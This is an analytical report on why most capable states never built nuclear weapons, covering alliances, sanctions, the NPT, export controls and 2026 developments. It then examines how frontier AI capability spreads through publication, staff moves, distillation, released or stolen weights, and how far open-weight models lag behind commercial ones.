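Most governments that could have built nuclear weapons never tried to. Of those that did try, many took decades or gave up, especially after 1970. Poor management and lack of skill help to explain the delays, but they don't do much to explain why other governments never tried, and most of the countries on the forecasters' lists belong to that group. Those governments held back mainly because an ally protected them and might stop if they pursued a bomb, or because they saw little use for one.

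By Bleek's count, 31 states at least explored nuclear weapons. Of these, 21 never acquired them, and 14 or 15 of those 21 stopped before launching a programme. A lack of skill can delay or ruin a programme that is under way, but it is unlikely to explain why these 14 or 15 states stopped earlier.

### Countries that had the means

In 1963 McNamara sent Kennedy a table, which Lavoy reprints, estimating how soon each country could test a weapon and how much its government wanted one. Six of its rows are below, with each country's protector at the time and what happened later.

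| Country | Estimated years to a first test | Estimated motive | Protector in 1963 | Weapons acquired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | United States | Never |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | None | Never |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | None | About 1967 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | United States | Never |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | None | Late 1980s |
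| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | United States | Never |

American officials thought Sweden would need as long as Israel to build a nuclear weapon, and West Germany as long as India. Of these four, only Israel and India built one. If know-how had been the main barrier, Canada should have been the first of the six countries to do so.

The estimates may have been too short because they were based on reactors, industry and trained staff and made too little allowance for tacit knowledge. France, for example, took six years to get from its decision to its first test. But doubling the estimate for Canada still gives four years at most, and Canada has not built a weapon in more than sixty. Tacit knowledge could also have slowed the spread indirectly, if governments abstained because they expected building a weapon to be too hard. There is little sign of this in the four countries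 that abstained. Their leaders argued about alliances, money and public opinion, and Sweden's kept paying for weapons research during the debate.

### Protection by an ally

A security guarantee makes a national bomb less useful, because an attacker already has to consider the ally's weapons. West Germany is a good test because it had the industry to build a bomb, a powerful enemy on its border and at least a moderate motive. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, but his government remained interested in them. In 1957 and 1958 it discussed joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle returned to power and ended the talks. Meanwhile, the United States kept a large army and nuclear weapons in West Germany. The June 1963 analysis had linked German restraint to American protection. That protection continued, and West Germany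 ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

McNamara's staff wrote that Japan's motive for building a bomb depended on China, and China tested one the following year, in 1964. That December Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that if China had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. In January 1965 President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan against a nuclear attack. By the end of 1967 Sato had publicly pledged that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them in. The order of events suggests that the guarantee worked, but public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also helped, because it would have made building a bomb very politically damaging for any Japanese government.

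An American security guarantee did not always stop countries from building nuclear weapons. Britain and France both had one through NATO from 1949, but Britain tested a bomb in 1952 and France in 1960. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. A guarantee wasn't necessary for restraint either, since Sweden was neutral and still didn't build a bomb.

The political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs try to explain such exceptions in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*. They argue that a weak state without a powerful ally lacks the opportunity to build the bomb, while a weak state with such an ally lacks the willingness. In their theory, the states that might have both are powerful states and weak states whose allies fail to guarantee some of their main security goals. The theory fits South Korea well. President Richard Nixon's government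 told Seoul in 1970 that it would withdraw a division of American troops, and Hymans dates the South Korean weapons project from the same year. But almost any government can name a security goal that its ally neglects, so the theory is easier to apply after a government has decided whether to build the bomb than before.

### Threats against friends

A protector can also deter an ally from seeking nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw its protection. South Korea had agreed to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. In 1975 American officials warned that they might block loans for South Korea's nuclear power stations and that the alliance was at risk, and early in 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase. Taiwan gave up its work on separating plutonium under similar pressure in 1976 and 1977, then quietly resumed some of its research. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist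 who had been informing for the CIA defected, and the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor it would have needed to make a weapon.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, thinks this kind of pressure explains much of the slowdown. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of him, nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. He credits an American policy, launched in 1976, that made military and economic support conditional on giving up nuclear weapons. He found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. Hymans's narrower list of weapons projects shows a similar fall, with eight starts from 1960 to 1980 and three afterwards, in Iraq, Iran and Syria. None of those three countries relied on American protection, which fits Miller's argument.

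Miller's article *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that the threat of American sanctions has deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, but that sanctions have not halted programmes already under way. Many scholars had concluded that sanctions against nuclear programmes fail. Miller argues that they looked only at cases where sanctions were imposed, which leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions dissuades eight. The United States then imposes sanctions on the other two, which are the most determined or the least dependent on American trade, and both carry on. A study of imposed sanctions alone would record two failures and no successes.

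South Korea and Taiwan seem to contradict the first half of that finding, since both had already started weapons programs. The likeliest explanation is that both governments depended on Washington for their survival, so the threat was enough and Washington never had to carry it out in full.

Pakistan shows how American threats to cut off aid and other ties could fail. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan's help, and from 1981 it sent billions of dollars in new aid while the enrichment continued. Such threats are less reliable when the government making them has higher priorities. They had little force against North Korea, which had almost no ties with the United States to lose.

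In a roundtable on Miller's later book, published by the scholarly forum ISSF, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence". Another contributor noted that most theories of international relations had failed to account for North Korea's success. The timing is also a difficulty for Miller, because other obstacles to a weapons programme grew in the late 1970s too, including export controls and the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The fall in new weapons programmes can't by itself show which obstacle mattered most.

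### Superpower cooperation and the treaty

The Soviet Union restricted its own allies more bluntly. For East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, McNamara's table lists no number of years, only that the USSR prohibits a weapon. The National Planning Association had put Czechoslovakia and East Germany in its top tier of capable countries in 1960, but the Soviet prohibition was enough to rule out both.

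American policy was less consistent. Miller (2015) writes in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* that President Dwight Eisenhower thought the European allies should have their own nuclear weapons, partly because American troops could then go home. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations also backed the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO countries would run together. Miller treats this plan as a form of nuclear sharing that hindered a general treaty. Lavoy lists it among Kennedy's measures against the spread of nuclear weapons, because Kennedy's officials hoped that a share in an allied force would make West Germany less eager for a national one. Both descriptions are fair, because the plan would have given West Germany some say over nuclear weapons in order to keep it from wanting full control. The Soviet Union objected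 to West Germany having that say.

By 1968 the United States had dropped the plan and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the Soviet Union. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this by saying that the superpowers had learned from France and China that an ally with its own bomb stops taking orders. Dane Swango argues that the treaty's universal form was a façade and that its real targets were West Germany and India. Miller thinks neither account explains the timing. He believes the Chinese test of 1964 convinced American officials that one new nuclear-armed state would lead to others, so they could no longer accept the bomb in friendly countries while opposing it elsewhere. China was a poor country in a region that had no nuclear weapons of its own, so its success gave its neighbours a reason to want the bomb and showed other poor countries that they could build one. Miller does not deny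 that Washington wanted to stop India and its own allies, but he is mainly explaining why it chose a rule for everyone, and the dates support him on that point.

The treaty's effect on other governments is harder to judge. A government that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by signing, so widespread compliance is weaker evidence of the treaty's influence than it seems. Robichaud, in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence and notes that Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed outside it, some of them with active weapons programmes. The treaty's inspections also missed a good deal. States chose which sites to declare, and in the 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly separated plutonium and that Iraq had run a weapons programme. About 140 states have since accepted a stricter, voluntary set of inspection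 rules.

The treaty may still have helped undecided governments. A state that would rather not build the bomb, but fears that its neighbour will, has less reason to build one if inspectors visit both. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, outside the treaty, to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and both joined the treaty later in the decade. But both had already moved from military to civilian rule, so inspection probably secured a change of policy that domestic politics had begun. Sweden is the other plausible case, because American analysts had expected its decision to depend partly on progress in arms control.

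North Korea is the only state to have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear member and then built the weapon. That is an impressive record for a treaty with about 190 members, even allowing for members that never wanted a bomb. The treaty made it harder for later governments to change their minds, because they would have to cheat or withdraw publicly.

### Controls on material and exports

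India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. According to Robichaud, the main exporters then drew up a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and a group of suppliers that began meeting in London became today's Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975.

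Such controls can slow a programme by denying it fissile material, which takes more money and time than any other part. In 1978 France backed out of selling Pakistan a plant for separating plutonium. Pakistan concentrated on enrichment instead, using what A. Q. Khan had learned in the Netherlands, and built a bomb. Export controls can delay a determined government by years without stopping it. If Kemp is right that most states can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, that delay is shorter than it once was.

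Export controls partly explain why later programmes were slow, but they also came too late to explain the most important cases of restraint, those of the rich countries of the 1960s. Sweden ended its programme in 1972, and Canada, which had its own uranium and reactors, had decided against the bomb long before that.

### Strikes and sabotage

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The Syrian strike seems to have worked, since Hymans treats it as the end of Syria's project and nobody has found evidence of another. He dates Iraq's clear decision to build a bomb to 1982, the year after the attack. Iraq moved to secret enrichment plants, and it took the 1991 war and years of inspections to dismantle them. The strike on Iraq destroyed the reactor but may also have turned a vague ambition into a larger and better-hidden programme.

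According to a summary of research on past attacks by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, strikes on nuclear programmes succeeded more often in peacetime than in war, and they work best when a programme is at its earliest stage. The attacker's legal case is also weakest at that stage. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. According to Lavoy, some officials wanted to attack the Chinese plants jointly with the Soviet Union, which refused. In September 1964 the president's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation.

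In a cross-national study of weapons programmes and armed conflict, Robison finds that a state is more likely to be attacked the closer it gets to a nuclear weapon, and much less likely once it has one. The danger of attack might discourage a cautious government from starting a programme, but it gives a government that has already started a reason to hide its work and finish quickly.

Sabotage can delay a nuclear program with less risk of war than a military strike. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.

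### Money, politics and the Swedish decision

Of the countries that chose not to build the bomb, Sweden came closest, and it had no ally to reassure or threaten it. Cole (1996), in *Atomic Bombast*, a Stimson Center study, found that by the late 1950s Sweden had everything in place to become a nuclear-armed state. But the American view at the time was that Sweden still needed at least two years, so "everything" probably means the know-how, the reactors planned for plutonium production and the military plans, not a finished stock of material. Even so, the Swedes had learned a great deal about weapons design and had no doubt that they could build a bomb.

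The Swedish government kept postponing the decision, and its reasons for building the weapon got weaker. Soviet officials warned that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the superpowers. Sweden also couldn't pay for a welfare state, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons all at once, and the governing Social Democrats would not give up the welfare state. They had spent years recommending disarmament to other countries, and their own voters came to believe in it. By the time the government had to choose, building a bomb would have done it serious political harm at home. Cole concludes that politics, rather than a lack of technology, ended the programme, and describes the decision as more of a moratorium than a permanent ban.

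Cost deters governments that are only half committed to building a bomb. It mattered in Sweden because the government wanted other things more, but it isn't decisive by itself. Pakistan and North Korea were far poorer than Sweden when they built their weapons, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan when its project began, said that Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if they had to.

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan argued against the common view that states build the bomb only to meet a foreign threat. He gave two other possible explanations. Politicians, soldiers and scientists may promote the bomb because it serves their own interests at home, or a government may build it or refuse to because of what it symbolises about a modern state. The Swedish decision fits all three explanations quite well, so it is a poor case for choosing between them. Norms can encourage states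 to build the bomb as well as discourage them. Being a model peaceful country helped keep Sweden from building it, while many people in India saw it as proof of scientific and political equality with the great powers.

Etel Solingen, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argues that leaders who stay in power through foreign trade and investment avoid the bomb because it would scare off trading partners and investors, while leaders whose support comes from protected industries and nationalism have less to lose. Solingen and Malnight (2023) write in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that since the 1970s, decisions to abandon nuclear weapons have been strongly associated with decisions to embrace the world economy.

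South Korea partly supports and partly contradicts the theory that countries with open economies are less likely to seek nuclear weapons. By its proponents' own account, President Park Chung-hee opened the economy to trade in 1964, yet he started a weapons project about six years later. An economy built on exports didn't stop him from wanting a bomb, but it made him vulnerable when the United States threatened South Korea's loans. India is a harder case for the theory, because it opened its economy in 1991 and declared itself a nuclear power seven years later.

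Hymans argued in his first book, *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), that very few heads of government really want the bomb, and that those who do tend to combine intense fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their nation's ability to stand up to it. This helps to explain why restraint is so common and why a change of leader can end or restore it. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because researchers have to judge a leader's fear and pride from speeches and may be tempted to find more of both in leaders who later built a bomb.

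### What the statistics can establish

Each of these explanations has a good case and at least one bad one, so from the early 2000s political scientists tried to weigh them against each other across all countries at once. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that divides the path to the bomb into three stages, which later researchers usually call exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will take a step in a given year if it has not taken it already. In its usual form the model is

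h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is the baseline chance in year t, each x is a trait of the country such as its income or its alliances, and each b is the weight that the data give to that trait. If having a powerful protector had a weight of −0.7, for example, it would roughly halve the yearly chance. They also used a multinomial logit model, which estimates how the same traits affect the stage at which a country stands. They found that nuclear weapons were strongly associated with economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak integration into the world economy. The last two results support the case for guarantees and Solingen's theory.

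Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke separated the decision to start a nuclear weapons programme from the possession of weapons. In the codebook to their data, they explain that starting a programme has so far been a precondition for possessing weapons (Jo and Gartzke 2006). Their article, *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), found that security concerns and technical ability affect whether a state starts a programme, while security concerns, economic strength and domestic politics affect whether it ends up with weapons. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start programmes, but the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. One would expect this if the treaty mostly attracted governments that were going to abstain anyway.

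Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* added civil nuclear help to the list of causes of proliferation. Surprisingly, the effect held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller disputed the wider belief that nuclear energy programmes tend to lead to weapons. He accepted that nuclear energy makes a state more able to build a bomb, but argued that it also makes a secret programme easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. The two studies measure different things, since most countries that received some nuclear help never built a power station. Sagan's 2011 review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, concluded that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civil nuclear power and weapons are connected.

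Mark Bell then tested the 31 variables that earlier studies had examined and found that none consistently explained or predicted which states sought the bomb. Existing models predicted little better than an extremely simple one. Solingen and Malnight describe his methods. He used extreme bounds analysis, which reruns models with many different combinations of variables to see which effects persist. He used cross-validation, which fits models to some of the cases and uses them to predict the rest. He also used random forests, a machine-learning method that splits the data repeatedly and can find effects that appear only when variables are combined.

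That result is less surprising given how few cases there are. A data set of 150 countries over 55 years has 8,250 rows, but at most ten record a state acquiring the weapon. A model that always predicted "no bomb" would be right more than 99.8 per cent of the time but useless. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events for every variable in a model of this kind, so ten acquisitions would support only one variable. There are more weapons programmes than acquisitions to study, but Bleek counts only sixteen or seventeen. Adding years adds little information, because Sweden in 1961 was almost the same country as Sweden in 1960. Solingen and Malnight also make this point, and add that one country's decision often depends on another's.

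The few cases are also not a random sample. The United States gave its strongest guarantees to countries that faced serious threats, so a simple comparison can make guarantees look weaker than they were. It can also overstate the effect of treaty membership, because the treaty attracts governments with little interest in the bomb. Because of secrecy, researchers disagree about which states had programmes. The causes may have changed over time. The treaty, export controls and American sanctions all arrived between 1955 and 1995, so a model that gives an alliance the same weight in both years doesn't account for these changes.

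Some of the measures are crude. Governments respond to threats as their leaders see them, but the usual data count disputes and rivals. Solingen and Malnight object that researchers use trade volume as a proxy for a leader's economic strategy, although South Korea traded very little when Park chose his. They have their own theory to defend, which they say Bell's 31 variables left out. But Bell himself concludes that a variable's poor performance in these models doesn't prove that it has no effect on proliferation.

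The country histories are better evidence than the hazard-model regressions, even though historians choose the cases and can dispute each one. For South Korea and Taiwan, records show when a threat was made and that the government backed down soon afterwards.

### Restraint in 2026

If governments refrained from building nuclear weapons mostly for political reasons, they could change their minds without learning anything new. Several conditions that encouraged restraint are now weaker than at any time since the 1970s.

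The treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it, and failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that an important reason was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

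Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, they quarrelled about each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. Drafters also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently to satisfy Russia, and the omission upset Japan and South Korea. Moscow and Washington had cooperated in the 1960s to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but that common purpose was much harder to see in 2026.

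The conference's failure has no direct legal effect. The treaty stays in force, its members still have to accept inspections, and no state left after earlier conferences failed in 2015 and 2022. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, writes that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out.

Iran may do more damage to the treaty than the conference did. It had been a member for decades, with a large enrichment programme but no weapon, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. They went to war with it again in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, by the Middle East specialist Ray Takeyh, argues that repeated strikes may delay Iran's nuclear ambitions but won't end them, and could make its leaders more determined to work in secret. INSS's *From Nuclear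 Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* recounts that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s.

By autumn 2026 the argument had reached the top of the Iranian government. In late September Melnikova (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* that members of parliament were preparing an urgent bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran would be the second state to leave, after North Korea. Melnikova did not expect a quick exit, and noted that Russia and China did not support one. In November Press TV's *Nuclear deterrence* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, as saying that leaders were debating whether to keep their pre-war nuclear doctrine. "No new decision has been made yet," he added. Days later, Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate*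 (2026) reported that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, was among those calling for a review of Iran's membership.

Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which gains bargaining power if its enemies believe it might build a bomb. The public debate is therefore weak evidence of what Iran's leaders intend. It does show that they now find it useful to discuss the bomb openly, after years of citing a religious ruling against it by the late Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

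Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. They might decide that having a large enrichment programme without a weapon is the most dangerous position, and avoid it. That lesson should matter most to states that have not begun such a programme. States that already have a powerful enemy and the means to build a weapon should be more influenced by the fact that North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has not had its nuclear sites bombed.

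America's allies have the means to build nuclear weapons, but most have lacked a reason to. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own if the threat from North Korea got worse. Three months later the United States promised South Korea a larger part in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had long protected allies in return for their not building nuclear weapons, and this arrangement still worked. In March 2025, when many Europeans doubted that President Donald Trump would defend them, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland had to look at the possibilities offered by nuclear weapons.

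Doubts about the American guarantee weaken two of the factors that slowed proliferation. An ally that no longer trusts the guarantee has more reason to want a bomb and less to lose if Washington threatens to withdraw its protection. Miller's evidence that American pressure works comes from governments that believed they would lose something valuable.

So far the European allies have mostly looked for another protector. Shortly before he became German chancellor in 2025, Friedrich Merz proposed talks with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear protection, and President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending France's. At the 2026 conference, several Western European governments had to defend existing and possible new sharing arrangements against states that thought they violated the spirit of the treaty. These arrangements don't add to the number of nuclear-armed states. But France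 and Britain have far fewer warheads than the United States, and allies such as Poland would have to believe that France or Britain would take a risk for them that they are no longer sure the United States would take.

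## How does frontier AI capability spread, and how much of it rests on tacit knowledge?

Every nuclear-armed state has had to build its own weapons, even when it had someone else's drawings. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, can instead be copied. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without knowing how its developers made it.

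In late 2026, the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best commercial ones on one broad measure, and further behind on some narrower ones. Building a new frontier model still takes judgement that nobody seems to have fully written down. Several companies already have that judgement, so the pace at which they match each other's old scores is a poor guide to how long a beginner would need to do the same.

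### What a frontier model requires

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting text. In post-training, developers adapt the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the program reinforces whatever led to success. Both stages require data, methods, engineers who can keep the process running, a great deal of money, and compute, which is the processing power of large numbers of advanced chips.

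Compute usually gets the most attention. In his Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) explains that models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and that the data centres used to train them are hard to hide. He cites an estimate that training with ten times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might cost billions of dollars.

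Companies that follow the leaders can train similarly capable models with less computation. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is about eleven times as high, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. The two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index of general capability, 148 and 150. Better methods probably account for some of the difference in computation, and training on stronger models' answers may account for more.

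Developers have published many of their methods. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. He lists several open-source projects, including OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes another, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Newcomers can therefore study complete examples, although none is a frontier model. The strongest downloadable models come with less explanation. None of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla checked included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

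Data recipes, training code, the settings for each run and records of failed experiments are secret, but they are explicit knowledge that a company could publish. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot reworked the training software for this newer model so that adding compute to reinforcement learning gave stable returns. Moonshot announced this in a launch post rather than a technical report. Rivals learned that the problem could be solved, much as later nuclear-armed states knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they still had to find the solution themselves.

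The best candidate for tacit knowledge is judgement about large training runs. A full-scale run costs too much to repeat casually, so engineers have to infer from small experiments what will work at full scale. During the run, they also have to decide whether a fault will pass or needs action. In 2022 Meta published the logbook from training a model called OPT-175B. Over two months its engineers restarted training by hand at least 35 times after hardware failures. When training became unstable, they went back to an earlier saved copy and changed the settings. The logbook records these steps, but a reader would find it harder to learn from it when each one is needed.

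AI engineers rely on judgement similar to what the weapons designers interviewed by MacKenzie and Spinardi described, but they get far more feedback. They can measure almost anything during a training run, save a copy of the model at any point and try many small runs first. People can acquire judgement faster when they can check it that often, and they are more likely to be able to turn it into written rules or software.

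Researchers' accounts suggest that engineering is the more explicit part of AI research. In Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), AI researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that by May 2026 most people its author met at the leading laboratories wrote code entirely through AI systems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from the stronger view that a great deal of AI research is essentially software engineering. If so, most of that research can be put into code, and little of it needs to stay tacit.

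All of this evidence is weaker than the evidence on weapons laboratories. Epoch AI has divided a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, but a task can be hard to automate even if it doesn't depend on tacit knowledge. Nobody appears to have asked dozens of AI engineers what they know that isn't in their documents, as MacKenzie and Spinardi did with weapons designers.

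### Six routes

Publication spreads methods, which has helped make a given level of ability cheaper to reach every year. Kembery cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of five to thirteen, and a projection that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls to about a thousandth in five years. On that projection, matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029. The lower compute requirement would cut the cost only about 140-fold in that time, so the rest would have to come from cheaper computing. These figures describe the cost of matching an old frontier, and the current frontier keeps advancing as that cost falls.

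Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2023 several researchers left Meta's AI laboratory for Mistral, a new French company, in what the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis calls the "Mistral exodus". Their departure didn't stop Meta from releasing its Llama 2 models that July. Mistral released its first model in September, and it scored 111 on Epoch AI's index. A Llama 2 model nearly twice its size scored 105, and one ten times its size scored 113. The former Meta researchers could evidently build a very good small model within months. But Meta had also published a good deal about its models, so it is unclear from this case how much Mistral's researchers relied on experience and how much on reading.

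In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. Kembery's example is Microsoft's Phi series, trained partly on textbook-style questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The Phi models matched or beat rivals about twice their size on standard tests. Distillation works a little like an apprenticeship, because the new model improves from examples of good work and nobody has to state the rules behind them. But the new model's developers need access to a stronger model, and they learn nothing about how it was trained.

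Publishing a finished model's weights spreads it most directly, and stealing them has much the same effect without the developer's consent. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Kembery includes information security among his main remedies for this reason. A thief could also take a model that its developer never meant to release.

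Independent rediscovery is harder to identify, because outsiders rarely know what a team has seen. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model called R1 in January 2025 and described its method in a paper. This looks like rediscovery, and knowing that such a model was possible must have helped. But OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, so R1 may have come from a mix of rediscovery and distillation.

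### What copied weights carry

Weights are closer to a finished product than to a set of drawings. They already reflect the developers' skill in choosing data, fixing faults and judging experiments, and a copy works as well as the original.

A model also lets people do things they haven't learned to do themselves. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do work that human security specialists take years to learn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000. People who run the model may still need some knowledge to direct it.

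Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the model's weights. The company couldn't have relied on a later fix, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

Users still have to buy or rent specialised hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the model in the class of three trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would fill about three terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in working memory. The hardware takes money, but a cloud company's customers don't have to know how to run a data centre.

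Weights alone are not enough to build the next model, because they come without the training data, the discarded experiments or the team. Someone who downloads a model can train it further and perhaps make it better at a particular job, but K3.1 Pro's users can't work out from its weights how Moonshot made its reinforcement learning stable. If every experienced AI engineer retired, existing models would go on working, but their successors might be much harder to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about uninvention could then apply to making new frontier models, but would not apply to using old ones.

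Kembery anticipated much of this in 2024. He argued that AI policy relied on a "Big Compute" paradigm, which assumed that dangerous models would be large, expensive and easy to trace to a few companies. He proposed a "Proliferation" paradigm in which models would be smaller, easier to hide and adapt, trained on scattered hardware, and available for download. He was right that downloadable models would matter, but the strongest of them are very large. His account better fits abilities that were at the frontier a few years ago, which smaller models can now reproduce.

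Kembery writes that under the older paradigm, releasing a frontier model's weights would be financial suicide, or at least a huge gift to competitors. Moonshot has since released a model close to the frontier, but others have held back. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba, which has published the weights of many models, offered its large Qwen3-Max only as a paid service. The spread of capability through open weights depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models, and they could stop.

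### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind commercial ones, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available commercial model first matched or beat its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown by the 29 days since its release, to 93 days. Its score was 337, against 368 for the commercial leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

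Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It found an average lag of four months when it counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the older commercial model was no longer significantly better. The average rose to six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that rates models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks another Artificial Analysis index.

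Open models lag further behind on specialised and private tests. Barry compared models' hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on eight private tests with results on nine public ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
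| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can handle | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same | Private tests | 8–10 months |

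The gap between public and private test results is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates of how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests, which would inflate their scores. Commercial laboratories also keep some of their strongest models private. Both practices would make the true lag longer than the measured one.

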